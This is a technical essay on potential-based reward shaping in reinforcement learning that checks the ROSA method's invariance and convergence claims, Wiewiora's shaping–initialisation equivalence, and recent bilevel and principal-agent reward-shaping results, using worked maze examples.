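In Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPS kept the benefit of the exploration bonus, while the earlier potential-based corrections did no better than exploration without shaping. Its guarantee assumes that the learning algorithm ends up with a stable policy, and in practice the method also relies on the agent's value estimates. This reliance could cause a problem in the two-goal corridor. An agent that currently goes to the near goal values a step right from square 1 at 0.41 and continuing on its present course at 0.45. ADOPS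 would cap the bonus for stepping right, even though that step leads towards the better goal. The cap would disappear only after the agent had learned better values for the squares further along.

### Potentials over what the learner knows

Another approach is to include the learner's knowledge in the state. In a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP, the state contains everything the agent has experienced so far as well as its present position. Lidayan and colleagues used this model in 2025 to analyse exploration bonuses and other shaping rewards together. A potential can then be a function of the history h:

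F = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁).

In the maze, φ could be the fraction of squares the agent has visited so far in training. It goes up each time the agent reaches a new square and never goes down.

Bahrpeyma reports two guarantees for such potentials. One concerns meta-reinforcement learning, which searches for a good learning algorithm across many tasks. The best algorithm under shaping remains the best for the original problem if and only if the added reward has the potential form over histories.

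The other guarantee, for ordinary reinforcement learning, is weaker. If φ is bounded and never decreases during training, then for any margin ε there is a point after which the policy that is best under shaping earns a true return within ε of the best possible. The fraction of visited squares satisfies both conditions, because the agent eventually runs out of new squares. A count of all the different images the agent has seen would be unbounded if the images contained random static, because new images would keep appearing.

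### What invariance costs

An agent may still learn slowly with a shaping reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that potential-based shaping helps some learners no more than a good choice of starting values. The proof concerns Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated return, Q(s, a), for each action in each state. After each move, Q-learning shifts the entry for that state and action towards the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state.

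Consider two agents that go through the same experiences. One starts with a table of zeros and receives the shaping reward. Its error after a move is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a).

The other receives no shaping reward but starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s. At the first update, its table is the first agent's table plus the potential, so its error is

r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

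The two expressions are equal, so both agents make the same change to their tables, and the tables still differ by Φ(s) after every update. Because Φ(s) is the same for all actions in a state, it does not affect the choices of an agent that picks the action with the highest value, or of one that occasionally picks at random instead. For tasks with a manageable number of states, Wiewiora recommends setting the starting values and leaving the reward unchanged.

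The equivalence also explains how a potential that leaves the best policy unchanged can still slow an agent down. Starting values below the true ones can make the time to find the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, starting values above the true ones keep this growth polynomial, because the agent favors actions it hasn't tried.

*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) uses recorded data to estimate an upper bound on the best return, and takes this deliberately optimistic estimate as the potential Φ. The recordings come from agents with sensors that the learner lacks. In one test, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop without a reading of its thigh joint, which the recorded agent had. Without shaping, it achieved less than half the performance of a robot with all the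 readings. Juliani and colleagues report that their method consistently outperformed both unshaped learning and shaping that ignored the missing information. Their practical algorithm approximates the bound, so some estimates may be too low. The theorem still applies, because any fixed, bounded potential preserves the best policy, but a poor estimate could slow training.

Wiewiora's equivalence is no longer exact with neural networks, because an update for one state also changes the values of others. Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 finding by Müller and Kudenko that adding a constant to the potential can measurably improve learning in such systems, although in the ideal theory it should make no difference.

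Another cost appears when an agent learns from several rewards at once. Over n moves, the shaping rewards add up to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀),

so the potentials of all the states in between drop out. Two ten-move routes between the same squares receive the same total, even if one makes steady progress and the other wanders about before catching up. If the agent learns from whole runs and the potential is zero at the end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. In the sparse maze, an agent that never reached the goal and learned only from whole runs would therefore get no direction from the shaping reward, however good the potential was.

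PPO usually works between these extremes. It adds up one-step differences with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ at each step, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Before V has learned anything about the potential, shaping contributes

−Φ(s₀) + γ(1 − λ) × [Φ(s₁) + γλΦ(s₂) + (γλ)²Φ(s₃) + …]

to the advantage of the first action. With λ = 0, only the potentials of the present and next states matter. With the common setting λ = 0.95, the next state's potential has one twentieth of that weight, and the rest of the signal is spread over later states. At γ = 0.99 this amounts to a weighted average over roughly the next 17 states, so the agent has more trouble telling which action earned the increase.

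Even this signal fades as V learns to predict the shaped return. Shaping lowers the value of the state and of each action in it by the same Φ(s), so it does not change the true advantage of any action. A potential-based reward can therefore guide PPO only while PPO's value estimates are still wrong.

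## Does the Shaper's reward meet those conditions?

Mguni and colleagues claim that ROSA's shaping reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The first part of their Proposition 1 is condition C.2, that the Controller's best policies are the same with and without shaping, whatever the Shaper does. The second part is that the Shaper's own best policy maximises the Controller's true return. The proof of the first part works under its assumptions, but the published algorithm doesn't satisfy all of them, and the second part is much weaker than it sounds.

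### How the proof works

Within a stretch of shaping, the discounted rewards F(t) = a2(t) − a2(t−1)/γ cancel. If the stretch starts at τ1 and stops at τ2, only the two ends remain:

γ^τ2 · a2(τ2) − γ^τ1 · a2(τ1).

Both terms vanish if the Shaper's number is 0 at both switching times. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the numbers at steps 5 to 8 are 0, 2, 3 and 0:

| Step | Shaper's number | Shaping reward | Discounted to step 0 |
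|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.06 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0 | −3.33 | −1.43 |

The last column adds up to 0. If the final number is 1 instead, the last shaping reward is −2.33 and the Controller is left with 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. This leftover reward depends on where the Controller is when the stretch ends, so the Controller can raise its total by going to places where the Shaper's final number is high.

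The sum in the proof includes the deduction at step 8, which the strict definition of the on/off indicator would leave out.

With the zeros in place, the shaping rewards cancel in every run, not just on average, even if the Shaper picks its numbers badly or changes them during training. The Controller also can't gain by changing its plans halfway through a stretch, because the discounted sum of the shaping rewards from step t onwards is −a2(t−1)/γ, whatever it does later.

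### Does the Shaper's best policy help the Controller?

Once the shaping rewards cancel, the Shaper's objective is the environment reward plus the exploration bonus, minus the switching costs. Mguni and colleagues remove the bonus by assuming that it falls to 0 after enough visits to each state. They also assume that the total number of switches, K, is finite, and treat the switching cost as a constant, K/(1 − γ). The Shaper's objective then differs from the true return only by a constant, so they conclude that the same policies maximise both.

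But the number of switches isn't constant, because the Shaper chooses when to switch. It incurs a penalty of 1 if it turns shaping on once, at step 0, and no penalty if it never does. For a given Controller policy, the true return is the same in both cases, so every Shaper policy trivially maximises it, including one that does nothing. The second part of the proposition therefore gives no reason to expect the Shaper to learn to teach. Mguni and colleagues address learning in separate convergence and performance results.

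### How can a stretch end on zero?

The Shaper can't plan to end a stretch on 0 because stretches stop at random. Instead, the program has to first draw at random whether the stretch ends, then replace the Shaper's number with 0 if it does. Mguni and colleagues say that the condition "can be easily ensured", which seems right for random stopping.

The zero has to come from outside the Shaper's policy, because the paper's definitions require every number inside a stretch to be nonzero. It's also unclear whether the Shaper can choose 0. The main text describes the set of numbers it can choose from as a singleton (a set with one member) and later as {0, …, m}. The appendix gives {1, …, m}, which excludes 0 but matches a network with m outputs.

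The end of an episode is a harder case. The proof covers runs that never end, but the experiments limited episodes to 200 frames in the mazes and Cartpole and 18,000 frames in Atari and Super Mario. If an episode ends while shaping is on, the Controller never reaches the step at which the last number would be subtracted from its reward.

This is easier to fix with the reward in the pseudo-code, γ·a2(t+1) − a2(t), than with the one in the objective. The program can set a2(t+1) to 0 as soon as the environment reports that the episode has ended. With the objective's reward, it would need that information one move earlier, before the episode had ended.

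The pseudo-code doesn't include this fix. It draws a number for the final state as it does for any other. In the two-goal corridor, suppose shaping is on at the square next to the near goal, where the Shaper's number is 0, and the Shaper draws 1 for the goal. With the published shaping discount of 0.95, the last move earns 0.5 + 0.95 = 1.45. If the route to the far goal has no shaping, the Controller does better by going to the near goal. Grześ found the same fault in potentials that are nonzero at the end of a run.

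### What happens without the zeros

The pseudo-code also doesn't set the Shaper's number to 0 when shaping turns on or off, and it omits the random stopping rule. When shaping is on, the program draws a number for the next state even if shaping will be off there.

Taken literally, this can bring back the profitable loops that the proof is supposed to rule out. Suppose shaping is on at square A and off at its neighbour B, and the Shaper gives A the number 0 and B the number 1. Moving from A to B earns 0.95, and moving back earns nothing because shaping is off at B. With the Controller's discount factor of 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 48, far more than a goal worth 1. If the program replaced B's number with 0 when shaping turned off, the loop would earn nothing.

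If the Shaper has only one number, v, to choose from, every shaped move in the pseudo-code earns 0.95v − v = −0.05v, so the Shaper can only make states less attractive. This is hard to reconcile with Mguni and colleagues' heat maps, which show ROSA adding reward along the path to the better goal. If the program did insert zeros, the Controller would earn 0.95v early in the stretch and lose it at the end, which fits the heat maps better. The program used in the experiments may therefore have included steps missing from the pseudo-code, or the Shaper may have had several numbers to choose from.

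In the pseudo-code, the Shaper also draws the number for a state twice, once when the Controller arrives and again when it leaves. Suppose the Shaper gives a state 2 or 4 with equal probability. The Controller may be rewarded for 4 on arriving and penalised for only 2 on leaving, or rewarded for 2 and penalised for 4. These differences average out if shaping stays on, because both draws come from the same policy and the Controller can't influence either. The second draw makes learning noisier but doesn't favour one Controller policy over another. A small mismatch can remain when the Shaper updates its policy between the two draws, which happens at most once per rollout of 128 steps.

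### Two different discount factors

The published settings use a discount factor of 0.95 in the shaping reward and 0.99 for the Controller's returns. The cancellation requires them to be equal. Write Φ(s) for the Shaper's number in state s, and suppose that shaping stays on. The Controller receives the number for the state at time t with a weight of 0.95 × 0.99^(t−1) and repays it with a weight of 0.99^t. The difference is −0.04 × 0.99^(t−1), so the shaping rewards add up to

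−Φ(s₀) − 0.04 × [Φ(s₁) + 0.99Φ(s₂) + 0.99²Φ(s₃) + …].

The first term is the same for every policy, but the second penalises the Controller for spending time in states where the Shaper's numbers are high. If the number is 1 in every state from s₁ onwards, this penalty adds up to 4.

Suppose the Shaper tries to draw the Controller to the far goal in the corridor by assigning 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the squares on the way, and 0 everywhere else, including both goals. If both discount factors were 0.99, the far goal would be worth 0.95 and the near goal 0.50. With the published discount factors, the route to the far goal loses 0.58 and is worth only 0.37, so the near goal becomes optimal even though the Shaper's numbers increase towards the far one.

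The pseudo-code uses a single discount factor, and the discrepancy appears only in the tables of settings. It may be a misprint, and using 0.99 in both places would avoid the problem.

### Standardised and clipped rewards

According to the appendix, the program standardises both the environment reward and the "intrinsic" reward (apparently the shaping reward), then clips them to between −1 and 1. Standardising usually means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Dividing every shaping reward by the same number is harmless because it only changes their scale. Subtracting an average shifts every reward by a constant, which can change the best policy in tasks that end. If the average and standard deviation change during training, the program may also scale a shaping reward differently from the later one that offsets it.

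Clipping breaks the cancellation. In the example with the numbers 0, 2, 3 and 0, the shaping rewards were 2, 0.78 and −3.33. Clipping turns them into 1, 0.78 and −1, which raises the discounted total from 0 to 0.47. If the program halved all three rewards before clipping them, the total would still be 0.29. The Controller often receives its shaping reward in several smaller amounts and loses it in one large deduction at the end, and clipping reduces the large deduction most. Clipping therefore tends to make shaped routes too attractive, while the mismatch in discount factors makes them less attractive, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

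Mguni and colleagues also tried multiplying the intrinsic reward by factors from 1 to 50 and the environment reward by 1 or 5. A fixed factor doesn't affect an exact cancellation, but it multiplies any remainder.

Clipping can also alter the task. If two environment rewards both exceed 1 after standardising, the Controller receives 1 for either, even if one was originally ten times as large. The policy that maximises the clipped rewards may then fail to maximise the true return, with or without a Shaper.

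### Could an implementation keep the guarantee?

Simple changes to the program would fix all of these problems. It could draw one number each time the Controller enters a state, and use it for both the move into the state and the move out of it. It could also set the number to 0 whenever shaping is off or the episode is over, use the same discount factor everywhere, and multiply the shaping reward by a fixed factor instead of clipping it. The shaping reward on every move would then be γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ, where Φₜ is the Shaper's number if shaping is on and 0 if it is off. This is the form that Devlin and Kudenko's theorem on changing potentials requires.

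These checks concern the published text, which may differ from the program that produced the results. The conference version of Mguni and colleagues refers readers to the "full code", but has two question marks where the section number should be. In the longer version, the reference leads to the pseudo-code. Ma and colleagues ran ROSA as a baseline for ReLara. They took the code for their baselines from the public library CleanRL or from the methods' authors, but don't say which source they used for ROSA. The original program would show which discrepancies are misprints and which affected the experiments.

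### How Bahrpeyma grades the guarantees

In the August 2026 survey, Bahrpeyma sorts methods by the strongest result that still holds, even if the original authors claimed more. For example, the 2015 advice method by Harutyunyan and colleagues drops from the top class to the bottom one because of the error in its invariance argument.

| Class | Strongest result | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Exactly the same best policies, under stated assumptions | Fixed potentials, PBIM, ADOPS |
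| G2 | Learning eventually reaches the solution of the original problem | PIES |
| G3 | Some other formal result, such as convergence or an approximate bound | ROSA, EXPLORS |
| G4 | No such proof, but measured task performance guides the choice of rewards | ReLara, LIRPG, BiPaRS |
| G5 | Neither a proof nor guidance from task performance | RND, the 2015 advice method |

Bahrpeyma puts ROSA in G3 based on ROSA's convergence proof, which holds under assumptions about the game and how the agents approximate values. Taken at face value, Proposition 1 would put ROSA in G1. Bahrpeyma doesn't mention the proposition when explaining the grade, so it isn't clear whether Bahrpeyma found the same problems with the zeros and the discount factors.

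Whether ROSA belongs in G1 or G3 also affects what Bahrpeyma's final count shows about rewards chosen by task performance. The count covers 21 entries that add a changing reward to the environment reward. Six of these use measured task performance to choose the reward, and none of the six is in G1. ROSA is the only one of the six with any formal result, and it would be the only one in G1 if its invariance claim held in full.

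Bahrpeyma thinks the two properties are compatible, but a learner that picks rewards for their effect on performance has no reason to pick rewards of the potential form unless the designer builds that form in. Bahrpeyma suggests letting the second learner choose the potential rather than the reward. A corrected ROSA would do this by using the Shaper's numbers as the potential. The survey is a preprint, and Bahrpeyma says it is not a systematic review, so its counts describe the selected methods rather than the whole field.

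ReLara is in G4 because it has no invariance or convergence theorem. Ma and colleagues expect the whole system to converge if each agent's own algorithm does, but they acknowledge that they have not formally proved this. They still claim that the learned policy stays consistent with the original task because the reward agent optimizes only for the environment reward.

This doesn't follow, because it limits the reward agent's objective but not the rewards the Controller receives. Suppose the reward agent can output numbers up to 1, the weight β is 0.2, and γ is 0.99. A Controller that received the maximum at every step would collect a discounted return of 20 by never finishing a task whose completion gives a reward of 1. A well-trained reward agent would probably avoid giving so much reward, but the form of the reward doesn't prevent it.

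Even a G1 grade applies only to the decision problem, not to the program that tries to solve it. Bahrpeyma points out that the grade doesn't establish whether a particular way of learning the potential will converge. It also doesn't establish whether a system with neural networks and a replay buffer, which stores old experience for later training, meets the theorem's conditions.

When potentials are based on the learner's own value estimates, Bahrpeyma suggests calculating them from a slowly updated copy of the critic and changing them less often than the critic. There is no proof that these suggestions solve the problem.

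Bahrpeyma lists reward normalisation, replay buffers and learned critics as areas where theory and practice often diverge. In ROSA, normalisation is a more serious concern than replay. The pseudo-code stores each shaping reward when it calculates it, so a later change in the Shaper's policy can't change only one of the two numbers that should cancel. Clipping, however, can prevent them from cancelling even if every number is correct.

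## Does training both agents together converge to a better policy?

Proposition 1 concerns which policy is best for the Controller, not whether the Controller learns it. Mguni and colleagues also claim that ROSA converges when both agents learn together (Theorem 2) and that, after some point in training, the Controller earns at least as much true return as it would have without the Shaper (Proposition 2). However, the convergence proof covers a simpler algorithm than the one they ran, and the proof of improvement contains an error.

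### Why two learners may never settle

A single agent's problem stays the same while it learns, but when two agents learn at once, each changes the problem the other faces. A change that helps one agent can therefore undo what the other has learned.

Suppose one agent controls a number x and another controls a number y. The first wants the product xy to be large, and the second wants it to be small. The only point at which neither can gain by changing its own number is x = y = 0. In each round, both agents take a small step in the direction that helps them:

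x ← x + 0.1y and y ← y − 0.1x.

The pair circles 0 without reaching it, and its distance from 0 grows by about 0.5% per round, doubling roughly every 139 rounds.

Agents with the same interests can also converge to a suboptimal pair of policies. Suppose both receive a reward of 1 if they both choose A, 0.5 if they both choose B, and 0 otherwise. If both currently choose B, neither gains by changing alone, so they may stay at half the possible reward.

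Mguni and colleagues look for a Markov perfect equilibrium, a pair of policies that depend only on the current state, where neither agent gains by changing only its own policy. They point out that a Markov game may have no such equilibrium, or several, some of them poor. Team games, in which all agents maximise the same function, are easier to solve, so they try to turn ROSA into one in their proof.

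### How Theorem 2 works

In their proof, Mguni and colleagues first look for a function that both agents can be said to maximise, and choose the true return, B = E[ Σ γᵗ R ]. Since the shaping rewards cancel, any change in the Controller's policy changes its own total reward by exactly as much as it changes B. They claim the same for the Shaper, assuming that its bonus fades to zero and its switching costs are constant. A single decision-maker could then choose for both agents.

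The next step is a Bellman operator, a rule that takes an estimate of every state's value and returns a better one. Let V(s, I) be the value of state s with the switch in position I. The operator T picks the better of two options:

T V(s, I) = max{ M V(s, I), max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ E V(s′, I) ] }.

The first option, M V, changes the switch's position. Its value is the reward for that step, minus 1 for the change, plus γ times the expected value of the next state with the switch in its new position. The second option leaves the switch alone.

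Mguni and colleagues prove that T is a contraction, meaning that applying it to two estimates that differ by at most d gives results that differ by at most γd. Applying T repeatedly therefore leads to the same values from any starting point. With γ = 0.99, an initial error of 1 falls below 0.01 after 459 applications.

One inequality in this proof is false. According to it, the value of changing the switch under one estimate differs from the value of leaving it alone under another by at most γ times the distance between the two estimates. If the estimates are identical, that distance is 0, but changing the switch still carries a penalty of 1. The proof works without this inequality, because each option's value changes by at most γ times the distance, so the larger of the two values does as well.

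The last step replaces exact calculation with learning from experience. The algorithm keeps a table Q(s, I, a) and moves each entry towards the better of the two options:

Q(s, I, a) ← Q(s, I, a) + α [ max{ M Q, R + γ max Q(s′, I, a′) } − Q(s, I, a) ].

A 1994 theorem by Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh then gives convergence with probability 1 if, for each entry, the step sizes α add up to infinity and their squares add up to a finite number. Step sizes of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on satisfy both conditions.

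The first condition also requires the learner to update every entry infinitely often. In a sparse-reward maze, it must then keep reaching the goal, which an unshaped agent has trouble doing. An ordinary Q-learner that met the same condition would also converge to the best policy, so Theorem 2 does not show that ROSA has an advantage over learning without a Shaper.

### The result with linear approximation

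A table is impractical when there are many states. The second part of Theorem 2 therefore covers estimates of the form Ψr, a weighted sum of fixed features of the state with learned weights r. Let PQ* be the closest such sum to the correct values Q*. ROSA's weights converge to a limit r* that satisfies

‖Ψr* − Q*‖ ≤ ‖PQ* − Q*‖ / √(1 − γ²).

The error is a kind of average over states. With γ = 0.99, it can be up to 7.1 times as large as the error of the best possible fit.

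In the appendix, Mguni and colleagues bound the loss of the resulting policy, which is more useful than a bound on value estimates. The policy loses at most 2/[(1 − γ)√(1 − γ²)] times the error of the best fit. At γ = 0.99, that factor is about 1,418. If the best fit were off by 0.1, the bound would be 142 in a maze where no policy can earn more than 1. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, the features would have to fit the correct values to within about 0.00007.

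This part of the theorem also seems to apply only to a Controller that has stopped learning, because the theorem's operator includes the choice of when to switch but no maximum over the Controller's actions.

### What the theorem assumes about training

Three of the seven assumptions matter most here:

- **An ergodic process.** The states follow a stationary process whose long-run averages don't depend on where it started. This suits a Controller with a fixed policy. A Controller that is still learning keeps changing how often it visits each state.
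- **Finitely many switches.** The Shaper changes the switch K times in total, where K is finite.
- **A bonus that dies out.** The bonus L is 0 in any state that the Controller has visited at least M times. The count bonus becomes small but never reaches 0. The published assumption also allows M to be infinite, in which case it has no effect.

The other four limit how large or how variable the rewards and states can be, which is no obstacle in a finite maze.

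Theorem 2 covers an algorithm that learns a single set of value estimates, stored in a table or as a weighted sum of features, but the experiments trained three separate neural-network policies with PPO. The published settings also give a learning rate of 0.0001 and no schedule for reducing it. If the rate stays constant, the squares of the step sizes add up to infinity, while the theorem requires a finite sum. Theorem 2 is therefore not a reason to expect ROSA to converge in these experiments, although it may still converge in practice.

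### The Shaper's best reply is never to switch

Even if training converges, it may converge to an equilibrium in which the Shaper does nothing. When the shaping rewards cancel out and the Controller's policy is fixed, the Shaper can affect its total return only through the switching cost, so its best response is to never turn shaping on. This holds for any positive switching cost c and any Controller policy, even a bad one.

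Mguni and colleagues avoid this conclusion by treating the switching cost as constant. But even if the Shaper had to switch exactly K times, the total cost would depend on when it switched. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the total cost is 2.72 if shaping starts at steps 0, 10 and 20, but 1.00 if it starts at steps 100, 110 and 120. A Shaper with a fixed number of switches would therefore delay them as long as possible.

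The error also undermines the team game. If the Controller already follows the best policy, B is at its maximum whatever the Shaper does. Mguni and colleagues conclude that the Controller's best policy forms an equilibrium with any Shaper policy. But a Shaper that turns shaping on can increase its total by stopping, so the pair is an equilibrium only if the Shaper never turns shaping on.

This equilibrium is easy to find without the theorem. The Controller follows a policy that is best for the environment reward, and the Shaper leaves shaping off. Neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone. The switching rule in Mguni and colleagues' Proposition 5 gives the same result. It turns shaping on where M V is at least as large as V. If shaping cancels, M V is lower than V by at least the switching cost in every state, so shaping stays off.

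At equilibrium, the Controller receives only the environment reward, as it would in ordinary reinforcement learning. Any benefit from the Shaper has to come earlier, while the Controller's policy is still changing. An equilibrium doesn't describe that period, since it is the same whether the Controller reaches it in a thousand updates or a million.

The argument holds only if the shaping rewards cancel exactly. If a stretch of shaping leaves some reward over, the Shaper receives it too, and may gain by switching whenever that reward exceeds the switching cost. The Controller then also has a reason to collect it, and Proposition 1 no longer guarantees that the Controller's best policy is the original one.

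### From "arbitrarily close" to "equal"

Proposition 2 is Mguni and colleagues' argument for condition C.1, which must hold in every state after some finite number of updates, N.

The first half of the proof compares the policies the Controller converges to with and without the Shaper. If the shaping rewards cancel out, the Controller can't be worse off at an equilibrium with the Shaper, because it could always use the policy it would have learned alone. But if the Controller would also converge to the best policy alone, the two policies perform equally well.

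The second half of the proof is meant to extend this to finite training. The shaped learner's return converges, so for any margin ε, it eventually stays within ε of its limit. The next step is the claim that, because ε is arbitrary, the difference must be exactly 0 from some point on. This doesn't follow, because a smaller margin may require a later starting point, and there may be no point that works for every margin.

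For example, suppose that after m updates the shaped learner's return is 1 − 1/m and the unshaped learner's is 1 − 1/m².

| Updates, m | Shaped return | Unshaped return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

Both returns approach 1. The shaped learner's return is within 0.01 of 1 after more than 100 updates and within 0.001 after more than 1,000, but it never reaches 1. It is lower than the unshaped learner's return at every m above 1, so no N satisfies the proposition.

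The faulty step would also lead to a false conclusion. When the limits are equal, swapping the learners in the same argument would show that the unshaped one is never behind from some point on. Their returns would then have to be identical from some point on in every such task.

It does follow that, for any ε above 0, the shaped return eventually stays no more than ε below the unshaped one, assuming that both learners converge and the unshaped learner never exceeds its own limit. This rules out a lasting loss but gives no information about speed.

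C.1 can hold if the shaped learner reaches an exactly optimal policy in finite time. A Q-learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate can do this, because its estimates only have to rank the actions correctly. In the two-goal corridor with γ = 0.95, stepping right from the start has a value of 0.774, while stepping left and then turning back has a value of 0.698. No other square with a choice has a smaller gap, so the policy is optimal once every estimate is within 0.037 of its correct value. The policies that PPO trains usually give every action some probability, so they can approach the optimal policy without reaching it.

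### Convergence results for learned rewards

Researchers in bilevel reinforcement learning have proved more about learning speed, specifically how much experience an outer learner needs to find good reward parameters, x, when a policy keeps adapting to those rewards. Let Φ(x) be the outer learner's loss once the policy has responded to x. Most of the theorems show that training approaches a stationary point, where the gradient of Φ is zero. This point could be the best choice of x, a merely local optimum, or part of a flat region.

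Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) give the newest of these results in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm updates the reward, the policy and the value estimates together in every iteration, which is close to how ROSA trains. They prove that the expected squared gradient of Φ falls to the order of ε with about ε⁻² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Reducing ε by a factor of ten therefore takes about 100 times as many samples.

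Their main difficulty is the inner problem. Earlier proofs often assumed the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires the gradient to be large whenever the policy is far from the best one. In symbols, for some constant μ > 0,

½ ‖gradient‖² ≥ μ × (distance from the best return).

Under this condition, every stationary point is optimal, so a policy can't get stuck. But policies in reinforcement learning often violate it. In the one-move version of the two-goal maze, the Controller goes right with probability p for a reward of 1, and otherwise goes left for 0.5. At p = 0.01, its return is 0.495 below the best, but the gradient is only about 0.005. As p approaches 0, the gradient vanishes while the gap in return stays close to 0.5, so no μ satisfies the condition.

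Gaur and colleagues give their own counterexample and replace the PL assumption with conditions on the initial policy. They also penalize the policy for moving away from a fixed reference policy. If the penalty's weight τ is large enough, the inner problem has a single best response in a region around the starting point. They prove that training stays inside that region with high probability.

This regularisation makes the convergence guarantee possible but changes what the policy learns. In the one-move maze, if the reference policy goes left or right with equal probability, the best response goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5/τ)), which is 0.99 at τ = 0.1 but only 0.62 at τ = 1. The guarantee applies to this regularised response, so it doesn't imply that the policy maximises the original reward. It also requires that the value estimator's features can represent the regularised values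 exactly.

Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, also obtain a rate of about ε⁻², but update the policy several times for each update of the reward. They reward the policy for staying random. Without limits on its form, the best policy then chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q(s, a)/τ). This formula shows how the policy responds to a change in the rewards. The log-probability of an action changes by

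(1/τ) × (change in the action's value − average change in value over all actions in that state).

The outer learner can estimate these changes just as it would estimate ordinary values, using the derivative of the reward in place of the reward. It therefore doesn't need the Hessian or the derivative through the Controller's updates, which meta-gradient methods use. If the policy network can't represent the formula exactly, some error remains in the gradient.

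The table compares these results with one from *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and with the first bound of this kind, which Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*.

| Result | Setting | Main condition | Samples | Extra experience for a tenfold smaller ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
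| Gaur and colleagues, 2026 | Continuous states, finite actions | Heavy charge for leaving the reference policy, suitable starting point | ε⁻² | 100 times |
| Saxena and colleagues, 2026 | Continuous states and actions | Reward for randomness, policies close to the exponential formula | ε⁻² | 100 times |
| Hessian-free actor-critic, 2026 | Finite tables | PL condition that depends on the regularisation | ε⁻³ | 1,000 times |
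| Gaur and colleagues, 2025 | Continuous states and actions | PL condition | ε⁻³ | 1,000 times |

The two newest papers have the same authors but describe the 2025 condition differently. Gaur and colleagues apply it to the inner problem, while Saxena and colleagues apply it to the outer one. The rates are also for different objectives, so a better rate doesn't by itself make a method better.

*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) adds that most analyses place no constraints on the inner policy. Those analyses don't establish what happens when, for example, a robot must also stay within a safety limit.

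### Which agent should learn faster?

Early work on bilevel reinforcement learning often used two learning speeds, with the reward changing slowly enough for the policy to keep up. Suppose the best policy for the current reward moves by 0.01 per update, and each policy update closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The policy then trails by about 0.1. If the reward changes a tenth as fast, the lag falls to 0.01. Some methods shrink the ratio of the reward's learning speed to the policy's toward zero during training. Gaur and colleagues keep it fixed but sufficiently small, with the value estimates learning fastest and the reward slowest.

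ROSA's published settings use one learning rate for all its networks, but Mguni and colleagues want the Shaper to learn faster than the Controller, the reverse of the usual arrangement, so that it can guide the Controller in time. If the Shaper learned much faster, it would in effect face a fixed Controller, and its best response would be never to switch on shaping rewards. If it learned much more slowly, the Controller would have time to learn the best policy by itself, if it could find the goal at all. Any lasting benefit would therefore have to arise before either agent has fully adapted to the other.

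The bilevel theorems don't cover this period either. If shaping cancels and the Controller always finds its best response, that response has the same true return for every x. Φ is then constant, so the Shaper is at a stationary point before training begins. The regularised versions have the same problem, because shaping adds the same constant to every policy's total.

The outer objective would capture faster learning only if it depended on a partly trained Controller, for example through the Controller's true return after 1,000 updates. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a teacher that tailors rewards to the learner's current policy to speed up its progress. But that teacher has access to the best policy and its values, which ROSA's Shaper lacks.

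### Paying an agent that wants something else

The leader-follower problem is different if the two agents have different goals. In *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024), a principal first offers an agent non-negative bonuses for state-action pairs, within a total budget. The agent then picks the policy that maximises its own rewards plus the bonuses, and the principal receives a separate reward that depends on this policy.

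In one of their examples, the agent's best route earns it 8 and earns the principal 2. Another route earns the agent 7 and the principal 3.5. With a budget of 1, the principal can place a bonus of 1 on the second route. Both routes are then worth 8 to the agent, which takes the second because the model assumes that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour. A third route would earn the principal 5, but it earns the agent only 6, so it would need a bonus of 2, which exceeds the budget.

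If the bonus were 0.99, the agent would stay on its favourite route and the principal would still get a reward of 2. Raising the bonus to 1 increases the principal's reward to 3.5. The gradient is zero on either side of this jump. Ben-Porat and colleagues point out that two almost identical sets of bonuses can therefore have very different results, which rules out the usual bilevel methods.

Regularisation smooths out such jumps. If the agent chose between the first two routes using the exponential formula with τ = 0.1, it would take the second route 27% of the time at a bonus of 0.9, 50% at 1 and 73% at 1.1. The principal's reward would then rise gradually with the bonus, so a gradient method could use the slope to decide whether to raise or lower the bonus.

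Without smoothing, finding the best bonuses is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits a limited capacity. Suppose the agent lands at one of N junctions at random. If it turns left at junction i, the agent loses cᵢ and the principal gains vᵢ. The principal has to offer a bonus of at least cᵢ to make the agent turn left, so it has to decide which junctions are worth a bonus.

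Ben-Porat and colleagues give efficient approximations for two kinds of environment:

- **Trees with random outcomes.** If each state has only one predecessor, their algorithm STAR gives the principal at least the best reward possible with budget B, but may spend up to B(1 + α). Halving α makes the calculation about eight times as long.
- **Deterministic tasks with H steps.** Their algorithm DFAR comes within Hε of the best reward, using a budget of B + Hε. If all rewards are multiples of ε, it finds an exact optimum.

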